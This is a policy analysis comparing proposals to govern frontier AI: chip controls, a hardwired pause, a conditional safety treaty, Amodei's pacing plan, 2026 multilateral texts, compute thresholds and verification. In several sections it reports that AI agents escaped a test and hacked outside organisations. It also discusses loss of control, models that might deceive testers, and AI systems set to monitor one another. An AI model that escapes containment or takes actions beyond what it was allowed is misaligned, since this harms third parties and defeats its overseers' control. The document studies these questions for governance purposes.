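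However, a country can make chips that train AI models without the best machines. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV lithography, so ASML's monopoly does not prevent China from producing them. Jordamøn (2026) reports that Huawei's chips are entering mass production and that China's most capable AI laboratory is launching frontier models on Chinese hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes enough chips in a year for several clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s. China would therefore have to convert or close its own production lines, and foreign inspectors would need access to them.

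Chip imports would add to the stock that China would have to declare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that US policy would let Chinese buyers buy just under a million Nvidia H200s. Beijing has so far held up these purchases, but any chips it let in could be used for training.

Fithian replied that the full plan assumes both the United States and China want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. He thought a secret domestic supply chain would be very hard to hide from intelligence agencies. If either country openly refused to join, the others could slow it down but might not stop it. Holliday thought the United States could pause alone for a time and perhaps interest China in joining, though a ten-year pause would need both. Controlling the supply chain therefore works better for keeping smaller countries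 from breaking an agreement than for forcing one on China.

### Progress without training

AI can still become more capable when chips are restricted to inference. Developers can give a model better tools and instructions, let it work longer on each problem, or run many copies together. *The Closing Window* lists new methods and greater use of inference among the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates the damage as almost impossible to reverse.

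The switch could even encourage this kind of progress by directing the industry's effort towards faster inference. Taalas claims its chip runs its model 74 times as fast per user as Nvidia's H200, although AI Central notes that nobody has published an independent test. Even a tenth of that speedup on frontier models would let people use existing systems on a much larger scale during the pause.

Holliday's answer covers part of the problem. Chips could refuse to run unapproved models, and neither a person nor an AI system could use them to train a successor efficiently. This should prevent rapid self-improvement through repeated training. It would not stop criminals from misusing an approved model, or prevent a group of approved models from becoming dangerous together. Limits on running speed, such as Aguirre's, would address the danger from groups of models, and testing models before approval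 would reduce both dangers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also considers using automated classifiers to examine prompts and outputs for prohibited AI research. This could help stop better algorithms from undermining the pause, but it would expose far more private information than checking whether a chip can be used for training.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute* goes further and proposes removing inference chips too. It warns that as long as AI hardware remains, it will become harder to rule out that someone is using it to build a dangerous system, and governments will be tempted to spy on people or build such a system themselves. Removing inference chips would reduce those temptations, but it would also give up the economic benefits that the hardwired pause is designed to keep, so governments would probably find it much harder to accept.

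## Proposals that regulate developers with little or no chip control

Some proposals focus on the companies that build AI, whereas the hardwired pause would put most of the burden on chip factories. If these proposals would monitor chips at all, it would mainly be to check what the companies report. The most detailed is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 at the end of their review of earlier plans. It would allow models of any size as long as they kept passing audits. Several shorter texts followed in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No government has adopted the treaty, and none of the later texts is legally binding.

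### How the conditional treaty would work

The treaty would cover developers that train a model above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues suggest no figure, leaving it to the members' AI safety institutes, which would also decide how to count computation and could add other criteria. Ideally, the rules would cover both military and civilian models, and both government and private projects.

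The developer would then face three audits. In the first, an institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during its development. Testers would need more access to the model than a customer has, up to examining its parameters and fine-tuning it.

The second audit would cover information security, and the third would cover governance, meaning the company's procedures for managing risk and its "safety culture". That term comes from nuclear power, where IAEA teams read a plant's documents and interview its staff to learn whether safety really has priority. Accredited private firms could do these two audits. They are less likely to require sensitive information, and similar audits already exist in other dangerous industries.

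The state would have to make a developer pause if the institutes found that its model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. Unlike MAGIC and TAISC, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

Chips would be monitored only to check on developers. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much computation each one used, while states would follow the chip trade through customs data, financial records and sales reports. Nobody would need permission to buy chips, and production would not be limited. The cloud reports would be little help where a developer owns its data centre, because the company training the model would also be measuring the computation. Inspectors would have to visit those sites, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might do this to reduce suspicion between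 states.

### What happens when the evidence is unclear

The draft sets two different standards for the institutes' decision. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires states to order a pause only if the institutes "determine" that it does. Suppose testers find no dangerous abilities in a model but doubt that they looked in the right places. Development would stop under the first standard, because the testers are not convinced, but continue under the second, because they have not determined that the risk is unacceptable.

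Many real cases could look like this. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score significantly, and that the UK's institute has said tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a good score is hard to interpret. A model that does badly on biology questions probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that does well may not help a novice make one either. Righetti suggested more decisive evidence, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. A regulator that waited for such a trial before every pause would often act too late.

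The treaty would also let institutes demand a safety case showing that risks stay below a set figure. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for a model that might deceive its testers.

It is also unclear which institute would decide. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to accept one another's results, because each may get deep access only to models built in its own country. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, so each government could be lenient with its own developers, as under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme.

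Neither the United States nor China had a body ready for this role. The American institute has no power to license or stop anyone. China had no official national institute when the treaty appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that allies can share this work, but the United States and China would have much more to hide from each other.

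### What the review of earlier proposals found

Much of the treaty comes from ideas that earlier proposals shared. Most used a threshold of training computation to determine which models to regulate, and called for revising it as algorithms improved. Many also included security standards for developers whose models exceeded the threshold. The international proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislators had. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Executive Order 14110.

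The proposals agreed less about the burden of proof. Some would stop a model only if tests revealed dangerous abilities, while Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The two readings of the conditional treaty differ on the same point.

Researchers also disagreed about whether to have a treaty and what form it should take. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos preferred a framework convention, in which states first accept broad aims and later negotiate protocols with specific duties, as they did on climate change. Others thought that rivalry between the United States, China and the EU made any new agreement or institution unrealistic for now, and preferred to strengthen existing voluntary codes, technical standards and summits. Scholefield and colleagues chose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders.

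They also ranked four ways of checking compliance from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing, inspections, and controls built into hardware. This ranking helps explain why their treaty includes so few controls on chips. The later stages of Belfield's and Aguirre's plans rely on hardware controls, whereas the conditional treaty could start without any.

### The incidents of 2026 and the texts that followed

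Scholefield and colleagues suspected that people might support strict rules only after AI had done concrete harm, so they wanted companies to start reporting incidents before any treaty existed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

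Three texts appeared in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

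| Text | Who would act | What they would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Member states, developers and cloud providers | Audit large models and pause those that pose unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier AI companies, then governments | Admit evaluators, agree safety standards and limit the pace of progress | Evaluators working inside each company |
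| Leaders' call | Companies, governments and UN members | Test models before release, share incident reports and explore a new institution | Independent evaluators, and possibly the new institution |
| White House accord | Six companies | Set up internal controls and a board committee | An outside auditor |

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not want training to stop, but thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

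As a first step, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

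In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's plan does include restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. These would protect the American lead while companies slowed down, but would not show what American developers were training. They would also give China less reason to cooperate. Belfield would offer China chips if it accepted inspections, whereas Amodei would keep the controls while asking for coordination on safety.

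On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarise them:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
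- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

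The first two principles matter because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A law that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

Amodei would also keep existing liability law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Obeying the new rules would not protect a company from being sued. Aguirre, by contrast, would eventually let compliance protect developers from strict liability.

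### What a waiting period would do

The 60-to-90-day wait is the most specific limit in Amodei's proposal, and it does not depend on FLOP. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each model and relies on its newest one to build the next. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and cut the company's pace by a third, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and cut the pace by 43%.

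A fixed wait slows a company proportionally more as AI research speeds up. If automation cut development to 30 days, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 90 days, a third of the unrestricted pace, and a 90-day wait would stretch it to 120 days, a quarter of that pace. A 60-day wait would allow no more than about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast research became. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would allow up to 26 generations a year.

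The rule would limit the number of steps but not their size, so a single new model could still be far more capable than the last. It would also need to define a new model, because companies often improve a model through further training and could call each improvement an update to avoid the wait. A company could also use an older model to start work on the successor while it waited. Enforcing the rule would require someone inside the company to see which models its researchers were using every day.

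### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claim that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. All of the developer-based proposals depend on this being true. The alternative is to rely on companies' own reports. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

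By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to admit them too. Elon Musk of xAI replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this reply did not commit him to any policy.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed these promises but thought that the companies had not fully kept them. They had given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators cannot judge whether a secret training method is safe if they cannot see it. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators hold such secrets, and the conditional treaty would leave the most sensitive tests to public bodies whose staff have security clearance. Companies would probably prefer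 either arrangement to admitting people who may later work for a competitor.

thezvi also doubted that compulsory risk reports would achieve much, because a company could satisfy the wording of the law without revealing anything useful. Anthropic, he pointed out, already had one safety framework for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. The power to block a model would give the reports more force, but officials would still have to recognise a misleading one.

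A hostile opinion column in Hot Air argued that the organisations likely to do the evaluating have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that Amodei's real aim was to control his competitors. The claim about his motive is speculative, and he would apply the same rules to his own company. But the concern about independence would apply to any company that chose its own evaluators. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators, rotate them every few years and pay them from a levy on the industry.

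### The leaders' call and the White House accord

In their call, the leaders ask companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. Only governments can make testing compulsory, however, and the call does not commit its signatories to pass a law. Governments would coordinate their standards, and a suggested UN institution could bring states together when AI reached certain levels of ability. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, the call does not create this institution or define those levels.

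Most of the companies concerned are based outside the signatories' territory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American, and DeepSeek is Chinese. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The EU can set conditions for companies that sell there, but most of the other signatories have much smaller markets. Some signatories, including the Netherlands and Germany, where ASML and Zeiss are based, have more influence over hardware, but the call does not mention chips.

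Several of the leading developers signed the White House accord, but it is voluntary and no government can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If an auditor found a serious danger, the company could reject the finding without breaking any law. In the same situation, the conditional treaty would require the government to make the company pause.

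### The positions of Washington and Beijing

The accord is consistent with President Trump's opposition to regulation. In September he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. But Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by repeating that slowing down was not enough.

On 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, and after the summit that week the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), leaving out Washington's term "super intelligence". As Bessent described the dialogue, each government could still regulate its own developers as it saw fit.

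Even this hotline depends on developers, because a government can pass on only what it knows. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent a week wondering whether the United States had attacked it deliberately. The hotline would work much better if both countries required companies to monitor their agents closely and report a breach within hours.

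### Is it better to start with developers?

Speed is a strong argument for starting with developers. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and eleven weeks later it was working with them. Many of the chip controls in earlier sections need new hardware or years of research. Scholefield and colleagues thought that security audits, governance audits and customer checks by cloud providers could begin before a treaty, because other industries already have similar requirements.

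Developer rules would also affect fewer people. Embedded evaluators would be highly intrusive, but only for a few large companies, whereas the MIRI agreement would also apply to university laboratories and individual researchers.

Rules on developers would also address the source of the incidents more directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used models that OpenAI had already trained, so a limit on training runs would have stopped them only if it had prevented OpenAI from building such capable models. A chip registry would have shown that OpenAI had many chips, which was already known. An evaluator inside the company could have asked before the test whether the agents could reach the internet.

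The main argument against these proposals is that a regulator can only send evaluators to developers it knows about. A military laboratory might never declare itself, a company could set up a subsidiary in a country without AI rules, and a criminal group with a stolen model would not volunteer for inspection. States have few ways to find such developers without monitoring hardware, which is why Scholefield and colleagues kept some oversight of the chip trade.

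The computation figures would also come mostly from the developer. Evaluators with access to a company's records could compare its declared training runs with its chip time, but only for chips that appear in those records. Financial auditors could help detect the largest runs. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, using 100,000 of them for 100 days would cost about $480 million, which is difficult to hide in a company's accounts. At the same price, a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only about $1.4 million and could pass as an ordinary expense. Developer rules with financial audits could support a high threshold, at least for private companies, but not one as low as MIRI's.

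Customer checks by cloud providers would close part of the gap without new hardware. A developer that had never declared itself would have to identify itself to rent a large cluster, and the authorities could compare the figure in the provider's report with the developer's own. A developer could avoid the check by buying its own chips or renting from a provider in a country outside the agreement.

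## Which layers each proposal includes and which risks they address

All eleven designs in the table below address chips, data centres, training runs and developers, although the conditional treaty relies on audits of companies and the hardwired pause relies on chip factories. A binding duty would forbid an activity or make it depend on permission, safeguards or tests, while a supporting check would only require records, reports or inspections that help reveal a breach of another rule. No state has accepted any of these duties.

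| Proposal | Chips | Facilities | Training runs | Developers | Further objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | Supporting check | Supporting check | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty: use of existing models |
| MAGIC | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Absent |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty: imports of AI products |
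| Belfield's four institutions | Binding duty | Supporting check | Binding duty | Binding duty | Absent |
| A Narrow Path | Supporting check | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty: applications, AI that improves AI |
| Keep the Future Human | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty: running speed |
| MIRI agreement | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Supporting check | Binding duty: research |
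| Plan A | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty: research, sensitive uses, AI-driven industry |
| Pause Button | Binding duty | Supporting check | Binding duty | Binding duty | Absent |
| Hardwired pause | Binding duty | Supporting check | Binding duty | Mentioned only | Absent |
| Conditional treaty | Supporting check | Supporting check | Binding duty | Binding duty | Absent |

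Some entries in the table were hard to decide. Trager and colleagues offered their licences as examples, and their proposed limits on chip exports would bind states only in the strong version of the scheme. The Pause Button's entry for developers is based only on its mechanism for locking finished models. Under the hardwired pause, model approval is optional. The table leaves out the shorter texts of autumn 2026 because they settle too few of these points.

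All eleven proposals would set rules for training runs in some way, so listing their layers does little to distinguish them. The more important difference is which rule would stop a dangerous project. That would often be a refusal to sell chips in Belfield's plan, the refusal of a licence in A Narrow Path, and the design of the chip itself under the hardwired pause.

The proposals differ most in the risks they address, shown in the last column. Plan A covers the widest range because it expects AI to transform the economy while the agreement is in force. Astral Codex Ten explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. Under Plan A, countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them could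 monitor.

### The thresholds in common units

Seven of the eleven proposals contain at least one figure. The table gives training in FLOP and the size of sites in H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Oversight of training starts at | Training banned above | Rules on sites start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | No figure |
| MAGIC | No figure | 10²⁴, except in the joint laboratory | No figure |
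| Certification (example figures) | 10²⁴ | No figure | 1,000 |
| Belfield's four institutions | 10²⁶ | No figure | No figure |
| A Narrow Path | 10²⁵ | No figure | 100 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| MIRI agreement | 10²² | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 16 |

The same compute limit can be stricter in one proposal than in another because they count operations differently. The cap treaty counts 32-bit operations, while MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent. If inspectors converted by bit length, as the agreement does when it rates chips, each 32-bit operation would count as two, and the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ would be 2 × 10²⁴ in MIRI's units. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ is somewhat stricter than it looks because his total includes earlier models that supplied training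 data.

These adjustments are small compared with the gaps in the table. The thresholds for oversight differ by up to a factor of 100,000, and the thresholds for bans differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's team assumed that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A government that adopted Aguirre's cap and never lowered it would by then permit models far more capable than any it had meant to allow.

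The proposals' thresholds would also move in opposite directions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. Miotti and MIRI's team expect to lower theirs as algorithms improve. Belfield's approach keeps the burden on industry light and the rules focused on developers at the frontier. But it would stop covering systems with older abilities as they became cheaper to build, which is a serious gap if those abilities are dangerous.

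### Which layer answers which danger

Drafters often name a danger without writing a rule for it. Miotti's preamble says that races between countries and between companies significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, but the article on an arms race contains only a promise to negotiate. The middle column below therefore lists the dangers that drafters name, with the layer they rely on. The right-hand column is inference. It lists other rules that could help, whether or not their drafters intended them to.

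| Risk | Named by the authors, with the layer they rely on | Other rules that could help (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Training runs: compute cap treaty, MAGIC, A Narrow Path. Training runs and running speed: Keep the Future Human. Training runs and research: MIRI. Training runs and facilities: Plan A. Developers: Belfield, conditional treaty | Chips: Pause Button, hardwired pause |
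| Misuse by non-state actors | Training runs and developers: compute cap treaty. Developers: Belfield, conditional treaty. Facilities and sensitive uses: Plan A | Applications: A Narrow Path. Developers: certification, Keep the Future Human |
| Racing between states | Training runs, through a joint laboratory: MAGIC. Chips and facilities: MIRI, Plan A. Developers, through common standards: Belfield | Chips: hardwired pause. Training runs: Keep the Future Human |
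| Spread to states outside | Chips: MAGIC, certification, Belfield, Keep the Future Human, MIRI | Chips: Pause Button, hardwired pause |
| Concentration of power | Research: Plan A. Training runs and research: MIRI. A shared allied project: Belfield | Chips, if several bodies share control of them: Keep the Future Human |

Most authors assign loss of control to the training layer, because a model cannot escape if nobody trains it. MIRI's team propose a halt to prevent AI from permanently disempowering people. They also list mass unemployment, war, biological weapons and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, but think humanity could probably survive those. They add that others may support the halt for different reasons, because it would slow these dangers too. That seems right for harms that need more capable models, but the halt offers much less protection against misuse of existing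 models, which people could keep running.

The developer layer is the main one that addresses misuse. A criminal group is more likely to steal a model, or bypass the safeguards on an existing one, than to train its own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably protect its models from cybercrime syndicates and disloyal staff. A chip registry would not help against a thief, who may need only a few chips to run the stolen model.

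States most need to see into one another's facilities to address the danger of racing. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, in which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners. Rules that bind only one country's developers can't give that assurance, and Gan finds that they may backfire. In his model, a monthly limit on risk, or a delay before a company may use its newest model for research, lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe. But if its rival keeps racing, the same rules raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world, because they slow the leader late in the process, when AI is most capable and the rival can catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is a good reason to doubt that developer rules in one country can deal with racing.

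MIRI's team and Astral Codex Ten agree on which layer addresses spread to other states, but not on how much it matters. MIRI's team estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement therefore needs export controls and, as a last resort, force. Astral Codex Ten calls the inclusion of other countries in Plan A a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, since none of them could do much with AI. This is more plausible because Plan A would put most chips under joint control early, but the plan lasts for more than a decade, so two years of protection would not be enough.

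The proposals give the least attention to concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* attributes much of this effect to open research. MIRI's team rely on delay to give governments time to build institutions before anyone controls a superintelligence. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday identify monopoly as a danger under the hardwired pause but leave the remedy to later regulation.

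A rule that reduces one risk can also increase another. Publishing research, as Plan A would, makes it harder for one company to dominate but easier for a foreign rival to catch up. Secrecy would do the opposite. The choice between publication and secrecy depends on whether a domestic monopoly or cheating by a foreign rival seems the bigger threat.

### Why the designs differ

Whether a proposal bans or licenses further training depends on how dangerous its author thinks that training is. A licence makes sense only if somebody can tell a safe project from an unsafe one. MIRI's team think nobody can, including regulators and international standards bodies, so they propose a ban. Belfield proposes licensing because he thinks scientists have a fairly good sense of the risks from the current generation of models, and that tests will reveal the risks from the next. The agency he proposes would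 promote frontier AI as well as supervise it.

Plan A falls between them. It would build AI at the level of top human experts and use it to solve the alignment problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would not require trusting these systems. Guarded data centres would house them, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. MIRI's team consider this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that the plan fails unless the systems are already aligned or reliably controlled.

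OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, which somewhat supports MIRI's side of this argument. Those agents were weaker than the ones Plan A would confine, but their test environment was far less secure than the data centres Plan A describes.

The two groups also disagree about how long a halt can last. MIRI's team would prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would be too short. Astral Codex Ten replies that going too slowly has dangers of its own:

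- Agreements collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might achieve a decisive advantage after something over a decade.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory.
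- Other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while the world waits for AI that might help with them.

The first of these points can support either side, since START and its successor together held for decades. The AI Futures Project has not ruled out the longer halt either. It sketched a stricter "Plan S", which a participant in the project's online discussion described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. One of the authors replied that this might even be better than Plan A. Part of the difference therefore comes from a guess about what governments would accept.

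The choice between writing a fixed number into a treaty and leaving the decision to a body depends largely on trust. MIRI's team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so their treaty limits computation instead. A fixed number also leaves rivals less to argue about. As a precedent, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would judge each model, which works only if other countries trust the institutes. Plan A's ceiling on abilities would rise in both countries at the same time and by the same amount. That is fair in principle, but the two governments would have to agree on how to measure an ability, and each would know which measure favoured its own companies.

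Drafters who doubt that an agreement will last are more inclined to restrict the hardware itself. MIRI's team considered shutting down the chip supply and decommissioning existing chips, after which a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this because the world would lose useful AI and they were optimistic that inspection backed by enforcement would be enough. The hardwired pause would replace the chips instead, while Plan A would keep them but make them easy to destroy. 80,000 Hours describes remote switches under the rival's control and new data centres in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new hardware without attacking its territory. The cap treaty and the conditional treaty use chips only as evidence of what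 developers are doing, so neither has a comparable safeguard if a government withdraws.

The proposals also differ on whether to track down old chips. Belfield relies on them going out of date, while MIRI's team want every sizeable cluster found. Each position is right for the danger it addresses, because old chips matter little in a contest to have the best model but matter a great deal if a model of some fixed size could be catastrophic.

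This also affects how soon they think governments must act. Belfield told policymakers that they did not need to commit to his agency or chip agreement any time soon, since stronger export controls would keep the option open. MIRI's team thinks each year of delay means more chips to find and more models that might be dangerous just to run.

Every treaty binds states, which then have to regulate their companies, so the practical question is whom foreigners may inspect. A national regulator can deal with companies that break the rules, and other countries then need only check the regulator, as Trager and colleagues propose. But if the government itself is the likely offender, other countries have to inspect the data centres directly. Plan A combines the two approaches. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and other countries could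 verify what those companies were doing. The MIRI agreement goes further and gives American and Chinese inspectors a veto over individual training runs.

An exempt international laboratory appeals to authors who blame haste for much of the danger, because a laboratory with a monopoly has no competitors to race. MAGIC and A Narrow Path both include one. The idea appeals less to those who think nobody knows how to build the technology safely at any speed. MIRI's team mention a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting the halt, alongside years of success in alignment research. Plan A has no such laboratory and would leave training to existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

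### One training run under eleven proposals

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a new general-purpose model with just over 10²⁵ FLOP. It has rented 10,000 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre, and at 40% of peak speed the run will take 29 days.

| Proposal | Is the run allowed? | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | No | The state stops the run by the end of day three, when it passes 10²⁴ FLOP |
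| MAGIC | Only in the joint laboratory | The cloud provider blocks the run |
| Certification | Yes, with licences | On the example figures, the developer, the model and the data centre each need a licence |
| Belfield's four institutions | Yes, without prior notice | Testing before release, and registered chips |
| A Narrow Path | Yes, with licences | A compute licence for the site, a training licence, and a safety case |
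| Keep the Future Human | Yes, if it meets the rules for its tier | A report of the computation and regular permission for the cluster to keep working |
| MIRI agreement | No | An exemption that neither the United States nor China vetoes |
| Plan A | Depends on the year and the ceiling on abilities | An audited research centre, and publication of the code and methods |
| Pause Button | Depends on a threshold not yet set | If the run is over the threshold, controls on the chips stop it |
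| Hardwired pause | Probably not in an ordinary data centre | A research site under international control |
| Conditional treaty | Yes, unless auditors find unacceptable risk | If the run is over a threshold not yet set, audits of the model, security and governance |

Using a declared site would not make the run lawful under the cap treaty or the MIRI agreement. It would only let inspectors see the violation early. Under Plan A, even a monitored site might be the wrong place for the run, because inference centres could not be used for any training.

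Belfield and MIRI disagree most. Belfield would require companies to notify the government only of runs at least ten times the size of this one, so officials might first hear of the model when the company submitted it for testing before release. MIRI would cap training runs at a tenth of this one's size. If the company were instead retraining a model that existed before the agreement, the run would be a hundred times the post-training limit.

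The hardwired pause would probably block this run along with larger ones, unless governments wrote an exception for it. Authorities would check that the old chips ran only existing models, and the replacement chips could not practically do the training. The outcome is still uncertain because the proposal is meant to stop frontier training, and this run is at least 40 times smaller than the one it attributes to GPT-6 Astra.

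Suppose the company trains nothing and instead spends the same 29 days running an existing model to search for better training methods. No limit on training runs would apply. Aguirre's running cap would not stop it either, because the cluster's peak speed is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of that cap. Belfield's plan and the Pause Button contain no rule aimed at this kind of work. The cap treaty would forbid it only if the model had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A Narrow Path would probably ban it as AI improving AI, and Plan A would confine it to a research centre. The MIRI agreement would prohibit it if the methods fell within banned research, but MIRI's team concede that inspectors would find this work much harder to detect than the training of a new model.

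## What each layer depends on, and how well it can be verified

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training runs only if they know where the chips are and what those chips are doing. Their list of chips will soon be out of date unless someone also tracks new ones from the factory. Even an enforced cap will soon stop preventing the danger it was meant to prevent if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

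A strong rule in one layer therefore cannot make up for a missing one elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four things that inspectors would have to establish:

- Models and their outputs came from the process that the developer declared.
- The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres can account for all their computing power.
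- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of these points and a 40% chance at the fourth, they would have a 40% chance of catching a careful cheat.

### Hidden chips are the weakest point

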